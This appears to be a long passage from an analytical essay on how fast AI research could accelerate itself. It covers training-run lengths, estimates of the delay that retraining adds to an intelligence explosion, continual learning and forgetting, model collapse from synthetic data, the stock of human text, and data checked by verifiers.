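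Counts that include more releases show shorter gaps between them. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) found average gaps of 29 days at Anthropic and 35 at OpenAI up to mid-July. Both gaps had roughly halved each year since 2024, but Segreto attributes part of the latest halving to companies releasing smaller updates instead of saving them for one large launch. In late September, Last Week in AI (2026) listed five new mid-tier or cheaper models from the two companies.

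The time between releases is a poor measure of generation time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only 12 days apart, so it must have been developing them in parallel. Companies also use models internally before they release them. Anthropic's unreleased August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out in November, so its researchers may have had a model of similar quality months before customers did.

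A company can also choose to lengthen the cycle. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He has also suggested waiting some days after training a new model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

### How long should a training run be?

Epoch AI studied 38 large language models and found that frontier training runs had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expected runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, around 2027.

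The limit comes from an argument by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. If these improvements raise the value of a day's training at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for the run is

$$L=\frac{1}{g}$$

Epoch AI assumed that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The rate *g* is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, so *L* is about 8.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues' original limit was 14 to 15 months.

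Faster research lowers this limit. If algorithms improved at twice the rate Epoch AI assumed, the best length for a training run would be about 4.8 months, and at ten times the rate it would be about a month. A company whose research was speeding up would have good reason to shorten its runs, because a long run would lock in algorithms that would soon be out of date.

With a fixed number of chips, a shorter run gives each model less computation, so improvements that depend on scale would suffer. But frontier models may need less computation than outsiders assumed. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. A 1 GW site filled with Nvidia's newest chips could do that many operations in less than a day using 8-bit numbers, or in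 under four days using 16-bit numbers. In practice, a company couldn't spread one run across so many chips efficiently, because each training step depends on the one before. Still, the amount of computation alone doesn't explain why a run would take three months.

### Davidson's estimate of the delay

Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examines how much retraining would slow such an explosion. It starts from an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. The number of doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten.

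To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time. Davidson proposes using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time, instead of training a better model. The cycle then becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

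Retraining causes a larger delay when acceleration is faster. If research speed doubled with every doubling of software, retraining would raise the number of software doublings needed from one to two. In Chan and colleagues' example, where the pace rises tenfold in 17 months, research speed doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. Retraining raises this to 3.6, which stretches the 17 months to about 23.

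Davidson also built a simple simulation, which produced longer delays. It begins when a company has just trained an AI that can do all its research, in a run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Half of the computing power then goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the model further. Progress is slow at first because a few weeks of extra training add little to a run that lasted 100 days. After 60 days the model's total effective training is 1.6 times what it was, and after 200 days it is 13 times. (The note's text says 100 times, but its table gives 13.)

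The results below are the months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the simulation. Real progress would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double research speed | No retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The last row also assumes faster progress at the start. Davidson discusses the middle row most, but the top row is closer to his best guess of five doublings.

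The two methods disagree mainly because they assume different training times when full automation begins. The 20% estimate assumes that the company has been shortening its runs as its research sped up. The simulation assumes that software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, doubling every month, but that a training run still takes 100 days. Each run would then end with algorithms that were three doublings out of date. By the reasoning behind Epoch AI's limit, the company would do better with runs of about six weeks.

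Splitting computing power evenly between research and training matters as much as the length of the run. Halving the computing power for research would by itself stretch the explosion from 5 months to about 10, which accounts for the whole delay in the 30-day case. Companies now spend a much smaller share on final training runs, around 10–23% in the cases that Denain and Wu and Epoch AI examined. Copying that split would leave more computing power for research but slow each round of training, so it isn't obvious which split gives the fastest progress.

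Both methods also assume that companies can spread training over enough chips to shorten it. The 20% estimate may overstate the delay because it assumes that research stops during training, although the two can overlap. The simulation adds training to an existing model, so it doesn't account for training from scratch. Neither method counts gains from post-training or more efficient inference, which could reach the AI researchers sooner.

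Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if the first training run takes 100 days. The AI 2027 timetable has nine months between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. Meeting it would therefore require shorter training runs or large gains from improving existing models.

### Why a fixed cycle rules out infinity

In the usual equation for AI research, an *r* above 1 makes software quality infinite on a definite date. Ord shows that this depends on assuming that every improvement feeds back instantly. He replaces the continuous process with separate cycles. If *A<sub>n</sub>* is the system's ability after *n* cycles and *f*(*A<sub>n</sub>*) is the gain in the next one, then

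$$A_{n+1}=A_n+f(A_n)$$

If each retraining cycle takes 90 days, only a finite number of cycles can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is also finite, however large the individual gains are.

Growth can still be faster than exponential even if a new model arrives only every 90 days. Suppose the first new model is twice as good as its predecessor, the second four times as good as the first, the third eight times as good as the second, and the multiple keeps doubling. After four cycles, or 360 days, ability has risen 1,024-fold, and after eight cycles it has risen about 69 billion-fold. The time ability takes to double falls from 90 days in the first cycle to 45 in the second and 30 in the third.

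Ability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the cycles shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they take 90 days, then 45, then 22.5 and so on, infinitely many fit into 180 days, and even a small fixed gain in each would be enough. If each cycle instead takes 90 days divided by its number (90, 45, 30, 22.5), their total length has no limit and ability stays finite at every date. Ord thinks generation times will reach some minimum. Progress would then speed up until cycles stopped getting shorter, and continue as a very fast but steady exponential until it approached a limit on ability.

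The practical question is how much a fixed cycle delays a large speed-up. Chan and colleagues' example can be recalculated with a new model taking over every 90 days. Between models, the AI workforce stays the same while ideas keep getting harder to find. Solving the idea-production equation over one cycle of length *T* gives

$$A_{n+1}=A_n\left(1+\beta cT A_n^{\lambda-\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *c* is the starting growth rate, about 0.154 a month for a first doubling of 4.5 months. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, software improves as follows:

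| 90-day cycle | Months after full automation | Improvement during the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0–3 | 1.5-fold |
| 4th | 9–12 | 1.8-fold |
| 8th | 21–24 | 3.5-fold |
| 12th | 33–36 | 54-fold |

The twelfth cycle brings about ten times as many doublings as the first. Reaching a tenfold pace took 17 months in the original example, but here it takes nearly three years, or about 21 months with a 30-day cycle. These two estimates are somewhat optimistic because they assume that each new model includes every discovery made before it takes over, while a real training run mostly uses the algorithms known when it started.

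Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a more general limit. If improvements take a fixed time τ (tau) to return as better research, small gains can't be amplified at a rate above

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

however fast the research itself goes. *R* compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly progress gets harder, and in the idea-production equation it is equal to *r*. The pace of progress can then rise by at most a factor of *r* per cycle. With an *r* of 1.4 and 90-day cycles, it takes at least six months to double. More chips or more AI researchers would not remove this limit, but shorter cycles would.

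In the AI 2027 timetable, the research speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold in about four months. If *r* is 1.4, that rise requires a new generation of AI researchers about every 18 days. If *r* is 3, a new generation every two months would be enough. The *K2-Horizon* team spent 13.3 days on post-training, which suggests that an 18-day cycle is possible, but only if post-training alone can keep making the model a much better researcher. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much the same model can be improved.

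### Models that learn while they work

*Continual learning*, in which a model updates its parameters (weights) from experience during use, would shorten the cycle further. An AI system doing research could then learn from an experiment the same day, without waiting for its developer to train a new version.

The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages earlier skills. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a persistent problem when developers fine-tune a model on one task after another.

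*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured forgetting by writing four sets of 500 facts into a model, one set after another. After the fourth, the model kept only 31% of its original recall of the first set. Each update could store only about 82% as much as the one before. At that rate, the model would use up 90% of its capacity for new facts within twelve updates. These figures are for one method, which stores new knowledge in a limited space within the existing weights. The paper suggests that a separate step to consolidate what the model has learned might help.

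Other methods use the model's own output to preserve its existing skills, although training on such output can also reduce quality. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a frozen copy of the old model generated questions and answers about those skills, and the researchers mixed them with the new training examples. Models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters lost less of their earlier ability and kept their gains on the new task. The experiments also showed that an average score can hide the loss of particular skills, so a company would have to test many abilities after every update.

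Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, used self-written examples in a different way, to check which changes to the weights would disturb the model's earlier answers, and made those changes smaller. In tests on five models, this reduced forgetting more than existing methods or training on the same examples did. Within one family of models, it prevented a larger share of the forgetting in larger models. That is encouraging for frontier models, but they are far larger than the models tested.

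Each of these protections adds computation to every update, because the model has to write the examples and then train on them or check new changes against them. The added computation may grow with the number of skills to protect.

The experiments also test a simpler kind of learning than research requires. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models just twenty facts in sequence and found that they used a new fact better after seeing it in varied examples than after seeing it repeated. To shorten the research loop, a model would have to learn better judgement from weeks of experiments.

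No frontier developer is publicly known to rely on continual learning to improve its AI researchers, and in August Ord still listed it as a skill that capable AI systems may lack. If a company had millions of AI researchers, each copy would learn different things, so the company would have to combine their updates into one model without losing skills, or train a new model on records of their work.

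## Do models get worse when they are trained on their own output?

Some methods for updating a model without damaging its old skills train it on examples it wrote. Developers do the same on a far larger scale when they prepare synthetic data, and anyone who collects new text from the web picks up some AI writing by accident. In each case, one model's mistakes can enter the next model's training data, and after enough generations this can cause model collapse. If the damage depends on the number of generations, a company that retrains every month would reach collapse in a twelfth of the time it would take a company that retrains once a year.

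### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest example uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of a neural network. You start with *n* numbers drawn from it and calculate their mean and their variance, which measures how widely they spread. You then draw *n* new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, discard the old numbers, and repeat.

The standard way to fit the curve, maximum likelihood, slightly underestimates the spread. It measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. On average, the estimate is 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance, so after *k* rounds the expected variance is

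$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

With *n* = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few unusually wide runs pull up that average, and in a typical run only about 13% is left. Correcting the estimate can keep the average variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of its original value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction, the variance converges to zero with probability 1.

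Rare values disappear first. In the original bell curve, 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and about one in 370 lies more than three away. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original level, about 10% of values still lie more than one original standard deviation from the mean, about a third as many as before. Only one in 1.4 million lies more than three away, which makes such values almost 4,000 times rarer.

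Text resembles a long list of separate facts and phrases. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that has learned exactly how often each fact appears writes a million new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those documents can't learn it. For a fact ten times as common, the chance that it goes missing is one in 22,000.

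In these examples, all the error comes from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources. A model may be too limited to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Training may also be imperfect, so that even a flexible model with unlimited data ends up slightly wrong. Each generation can add to the errors it inherits.

### The experiments that started the debate

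Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The output formed a dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next generation of the model. They then repeated the process for later generations.

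Each generation's score was its perplexity on the original test articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It rose from 20 to 28 when later generations were trained without any of the original data. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The sample outputs look much worse than those scores suggest. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled history of church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models wrote more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts, but they also wrote some that the original would never have produced.

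The study appeared in *Nature* and drew wide press coverage. Its theory is sound, but its main experiment removed almost every protection a developer would have. It discarded the real data and did not check the models' output. It also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes some variety by itself.

### Keeping the old data

Developers keep their original data after each training run, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of models. In both, each model was trained from scratch and then wrote a new dataset as large as the original. In one series, the next model trained only on the newest dataset, while in the other it trained on the original and everything written since. The table shows the error on test stories, where lower is better.

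| Model | First generation | Fourth, old data kept | Fourth, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

When each generation's output replaced the earlier training data, the smallest model's error reached 2.91 by the tenth generation. It reached 9.85 when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words. The way a developer generates text can therefore matter as much as the number of generations.

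The chains that kept their data improved, perhaps partly because they trained for longer, since each model made one pass through its data and by the fourth generation there was four times as much. A control chain with equally large but wholly synthetic datasets still got worse, reaching 2.18, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two regimes.

The "real" data in this experiment were TinyStories, simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. These stories contain few rare facts for a model to lose. When the same team used photographs of faces, keeping the old data slowed the damage but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses no longer seemed to appear.

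Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the two regimes mathematically for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose there are *d* inputs, *T* examples in each round and random noise of variance σ² in the answers. After *n* rounds, the expected errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

$$E_{\text{keep}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

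The fraction is the first model's error. If the developer replaces the data each round, every round adds that amount again. If the developer keeps all the data, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, which shrinks its effect on the squared error to 1/*i*². The total error is then at most π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if the data is replaced and about 1.6 times if it is all kept. It is about 5 times if each round uses a larger, wholly synthetic dataset.

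This bound is reassuring for a developer worried about accidental contamination, but less so for a company hoping its models will improve themselves, because every later model in the calculation is somewhat worse than the first.

### Why the studies seem to contradict one another

Later in 2024, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reported that even 1% of synthetic data could be enough to cause collapse. They also studied linear regression, but mixed real and synthetic examples in fixed proportions and let the total grow. With many examples, the error is roughly

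$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the synthetic answers differ from the true ones. More data shrinks only the first term, so the error eventually stops falling.

At a 1% share, though, the second term is only 0.0001*c*², compared with 0.25*c*² at 50%. If *c*² and σ² are equal, contamination at 1% does as much harm as ordinary noise only when there are 10,000 examples for every input. The result at 1% therefore describes a very small limit on further improvement rather than a ruined model. The limit assumes that the synthetic data never gets better.

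In tests on GPT-2 models, Dohmatob and colleagues found that moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed the gains from more data. They expected the gains to stop eventually but did not run the experiment that far. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, described collapse as a change in how much a model gains from extra data and found that models could also lose skills.

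These results are compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound. The error levels off in both settings, after rising in one and falling in the other. Neither result gives a reason to expect a model to improve much by training on unchecked text from its predecessor, if the predecessor is no better than the model's other sources.

Joshua Kazdan and colleagues compared the regimes in more settings and confirmed mathematically that error can grow without limit when new data replaces old, but not when data accumulates. In a middle case, where a developer keeps all the data but can train only on a fixed-size sample of it, the error seemed to level off, though at the time nobody had proved that it must. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Kazdan's team also found that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained purely on real data.

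Accumulation doesn't always work, either. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that it keeps every generation close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero, but only under certain conditions. The most important condition is smoothness, meaning a small change in a model's parameters changes its output only slightly. Each round must also add enough data, although the amount required rises very slowly with the number of rounds.

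Without smoothness, collapse can happen in the second generation. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's examples, the true data lie evenly between 0 and 1. The first fit is nearly perfect but leaves a tiny chance of producing a number between 2 and 3. About one time in five, at least one of the new samples lands there. The second fit then puts a tall spike of probability on the stray number and is badly wrong, although all the original data are still in the training set. They call such examples artificial and think neural networks mostly meet the conditions they assume, at least approximately.

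Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. Some researchers use the term for any increase in error, and others only for an error that grows without limit. It can also mean a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, the appearance of invented ones, or smaller gains from extra data. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it concluded that the model had collapsed, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

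Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how long total collapse would take. In a simple model that redraws its data each round, the expected number of rounds until all examples are identical is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed total collapse beginning. But total collapse is the slowest kind of failure. A fact that appears only once in a dataset of any size can vanish in a single round.

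Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average error is unlikely to rise catastrophically in practice, but that models will lose some rare data. Several of them had worked on the accumulation experiments, so they were judging a dispute they had taken part in. Still, their conclusion about rare data goes against their side's more optimistic reading.

A developer that keeps its original data and earlier models can start again from them if a later model collapses. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible, which is true when the developer has trained a chain of models on one another's output and thrown away the original data.

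### Filters can protect rare cases or remove them

None of the chains described so far checked what the models wrote. A check adds information from outside the chain. For example, a calculator that rejects wrong sums keeps a model's arithmetic mistakes out of its successor's training data. Barzilai and Shamir cite three studies in which even minimal feedback about what is true substantially reduced the risk of collapse.

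*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each generation of models could improve on the last, not just avoid damage. The models wrote new problems, a stronger outside model checked and corrected the answers, and the next generation trained on all the checked data so far.

Average scores rose, but not every skill improved. In a test on school mathematics, a Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic data got better at problems about money, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. Models that generate their own training problems tend to produce the kinds they already solve well. Luo and colleagues responded by generating problems aimed at each model's weaknesses and selecting those to which the model gave several plausible but conflicting answers.

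With this method, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%. Training on human-written data gave 71.9%, and two simpler ways of generating synthetic data gave 71.2% and 71.5%. These gains are small, and the stronger outside model supplied some of the knowledge. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to use, so it would need to check with tests, experiments or people instead.

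Filtering synthetic data poorly can be worse than not filtering it at all. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines organisations that each hold only part of the real data and keep synthetic examples that resemble their part. A hospital that mostly treats adults might reject accurate synthetic records of childhood diseases because they look unusual. Each round of filtering would narrow the data further, so collapse would come sooner. The danger is greatest where real data is scarce, because there is then the least evidence that an unusual example is valid.

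The same problem can arise before training begins, when a program chooses which inputs a model may use. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) took a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements but only 71 observations and replaced the real outcomes with a model's predictions, generation after generation. Three selection methods increasingly chose different genes from those they had chosen using real outcomes. Final models that used these altered selections did worse even when the researchers trained them on real outcomes, because later training cannot restore an input that the program has dropped.

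Keeping old data helps in this setting only if useful inputs still rank above useless ones in the combined data. AI companies face a similar risk if they use their own models to score training text. If a model learns to give low scores to an unusual but valuable kind of document, later models may be trained on very few of them.

### Which experiments resemble real development?

Schaeffer and colleagues believe that frontier companies normally enlarge their datasets by adding new human and AI text to their old data, and that their filtering improves over time. The share of human text falls, but it is unclear whether it will approach zero. No experiment covered here combines old data, new human text and checks on the models' output.

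| Experiment | Old data kept | New human or real data | Output checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, main test | No | No | No | Marked decline |
| Shumailov and colleagues, second test | 10% each round | No | No | Slight decline |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No decline in language models; faces lost detail |
| Khelifa and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Depended on the share of fresh data |
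| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Higher average scores; some weak skills declined with ordinary synthetic data |

The effect of new real data is clearest in Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. In each round, a share α (alpha) of the training data is fresh and real, and the rest comes from the latest model. When errors are small, the influence of an error from *m* generations ago is multiplied by

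$$(1-\alpha)^{2m}$$

With 10% fresh data, an error keeps 81% of its influence after one generation and 12% after ten. With 50%, it keeps 25% after one. If every generation adds an error of the same size, the total levels off at roughly 5.3 times that size with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50% and 1.01 times with 90%, leaving aside constant factors in the formula. Khelifa and colleagues ran 20 generations on artificial data and also found that the output was more stable with more fresh data. It dispersed steadily at 10%, spread moderately at 50% and stayed stable at 90%.

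This matters for a fast loop because people don't write more when companies retrain more often. Suppose new human text makes up half of the training data when a company retrains once a year. If the company retrained every 18 days on datasets of the same size, new human text would make up only about 2.5%, and accumulated error would level off at about 20 times the error of one generation instead of 1.3 times. The company could avoid most of this by reusing its archive of human text, which doesn't become outdated in a few weeks. Reusing the archive wouldn't add newer knowledge, but it can preserve old facts that the latest model's output leaves out.

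Real models also learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents developers as a network in which an arrow runs from each source of data to every model that learns from it. Human data and models that no longer change are stable sources. If one model learns only from its own output and collapses, a second model that learns from both the first and a stable source will collapse too, because the data from the first keeps getting worse. If every model instead learns directly or indirectly from a stable source, errors stay limited over any number of rounds.

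The web probably resembles the second network more than the first. A frontier developer has its own archive of human text, and much of the AI writing it collects comes from companies that also have archives. The connection to human text is weaker for rare subjects, where the archive may hold only a handful of documents and newer AI pages may copy one another.

### AI text on the web and signs of damage

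In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that this was a thousandth of all the words people produce. Altman's figure is nearly three years old, and much of that text presumably stayed in private conversations, so it does not show how much of the writing on the web is by AI.

Wu and colleagues cite studies that found AI-made material in web content, in benchmark datasets and in the answers of crowd workers paid to label data. Data that developers buy from crowd workers as human work may therefore be AI-made. The amount of AI text is also hard to estimate, because AI text gets harder to recognise as models improve.

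*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) treats any large collection of web text as contaminated to an unknown degree. The team's software scores whole collections rather than single documents. It looks for a narrow vocabulary, a shortage of rare phrases and unusually close agreement between three small language models about how predictable the text is. Legal documents, medical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so the team had to calibrate the software separately for each field. Their first, simpler threshold raised four times as many false alarms as intended.

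When Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned small models on text contaminated with AI writing, they found no loss of accuracy from the contamination. Removing more text than was contaminated carried its own risk. The test covered only one generation of AI writing, so it can't show what happens after many generations.

Frontier models show no sign of a general decline. Pre-training loss at OpenAI and Anthropic has recently fallen, even after several years in which AI text spread online and developers deliberately added synthetic data. This is strong evidence against a broad collapse so far.

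Pre-training loss is much less informative about rare cases because it is an average over a great deal of text. A model could predict common material better while losing obscure facts, minority dialects or unusual styles. Schaeffer and colleagues regard a loss of diversity as an existing problem and cite several studies of it from 2024. Recursive training is one possible cause, but post-training that rewards one preferred style of answer could also make a model's output more uniform.

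A developer could separate these causes by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of web text, the first on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the second on text from 2026. It would then test both copies, before any post-training, on rare facts that were already on record in 2022. If the second copy got fewer of them right, that would suggest the newer text was the cause, though the web has changed in other ways since 2022. The developer could then add human-written documents about those facts to the second copy's training data to see how easily it could repair the loss.

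## Can synthetic data take over where human data runs out?

A company can guard against model collapse by reusing its archive of human text, but the archive won't make the next model much better than the last. A much better model requires more data, better data, or ways to learn more from the data the company has. Until recently, the company could collect more data from the web.

### How much human text is there?

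*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) gives the usual estimate of how much text is on the web. It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and assumes about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. The median estimate for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. The estimate for the whole web, including text that search engines don't reach, is about 3,100 trillion.

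Only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, but a model can read the same text several times, which Epoch AI counts as having three to five times as much. These two corrections roughly cancel. Epoch AI puts the usable stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, one model's training set would be as large as the stock of usable text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated the growth at 2.7-fold a year and suggested that companies might exhaust public text before 2027.

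AI companies may not have run out of human-written text yet. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a training run using the whole stock would take about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. Anthropic's chief architect has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. Companies often train smaller models on far more text than that rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Even ten times as much text would be 180 trillion tokens, which is below the central estimate of the stock.

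Good text is scarcer than text in general. Will DePue warns in *A Stargate for Data* that companies are also running short of hard problems with gradable answers, which reinforcement learning needs. Images and video could increase the total stock of training data tenfold or more if a model learned as much from them as from text, but Epoch AI is unsure that it would.

### Rewriting the web and copying other models

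The simplest way to make synthetic data is to have a model rewrite existing pages. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with web pages that a model had rewritten as clear prose or as questions and answers, and with new textbook chapters that a model had written from outlines.

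| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rewritten pages | No faster |
| One third rewritten, two thirds web | Same error reached 5–10 times faster with large datasets |
| All textbooks | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rewritten text was about 30%. Mixing probably helps because each source fills gaps in the other. The rewritten pages were cleaner but used a slightly narrower range of words.

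The speed-up would probably be smaller for a frontier company. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning the text, which companies already do in other ways. They also found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text than smaller ones, and their largest model was tiny by current standards.

Rewriting adds little that is not already in the original pages. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a way to get more from the same pages by rewarding rewrites according to how they influence the model being trained. The paper also describes keeping the new text grounded in its source as essential. This guards against made-up content but limits how much new knowledge rewriting can supply.

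A developer can instead train its model on the output of a stronger one. Companies routinely use their largest models to teach smaller, cheaper ones. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), by the news site Transformer, Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on Claude's output without permission. Copying lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else paid for, but it doesn't help the leading company build a stronger model.

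A stronger teacher doesn't always help, either. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures that included the rewritten text. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was better for training than text from the smallest. Text from the largest was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's when pages were rewritten as questions and answers, and worse when they were rewritten as clear prose. This test covers only rewriting, where the knowledge comes from the page. A stronger teacher should matter more when it has to solve a problem.

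### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. If it trained on all its answers, 90% of its examples would be wrong. If it instead writes eight answers to each problem and a perfect checker discards the wrong ones, each problem has a 57% chance of yielding at least one correct answer. The model then trains only on correct answers, because the checker has added information the model lacked about which ones were right.

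Checked synthetic data can be better than human data, though the evidence here comes from small models. Luo and colleagues found that synthetic problems aimed at a model's weaknesses raised its scores more than human-written data did, while ordinary synthetic problems raised them less. The same stronger model corrected the answers in both synthetic sets, so the difference between them came from the choice of problems.

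Reinforcement learning uses the same principle on a much larger scale. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers. The model generated trillions of tokens attempting them, very roughly 100,000 for every human-made token. Training of this kind accounts for much of the gain from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3.

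For longer tasks, companies build *environments*, simulated workplaces where a model can act and be scored. These include copies of shopping websites, computer desktops and large software projects. Building a good one takes skill. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by the company Mechanize in which one engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix a single weakness in a frontier model. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire, and that going too fast would "just produce slop".

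In *self-play*, the model also supplies its own opponents or problems. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The winner of each game was immediately clear from the rules, and each game took almost no computation. Language models can do something similar when running code can check their answers, as in Absolute Zero, although they tend to set problems they can already solve.

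### Where checking fails

AI has progressed fastest in code and mathematics because a computer can check much of the work in seconds, at little cost and with few mistakes.

On hard problems, even a checker with a low error rate can accept mostly wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 69% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 17% are. A checker that was good enough for last year's problems can therefore fill the training data with errors when the company moves on to harder ones.

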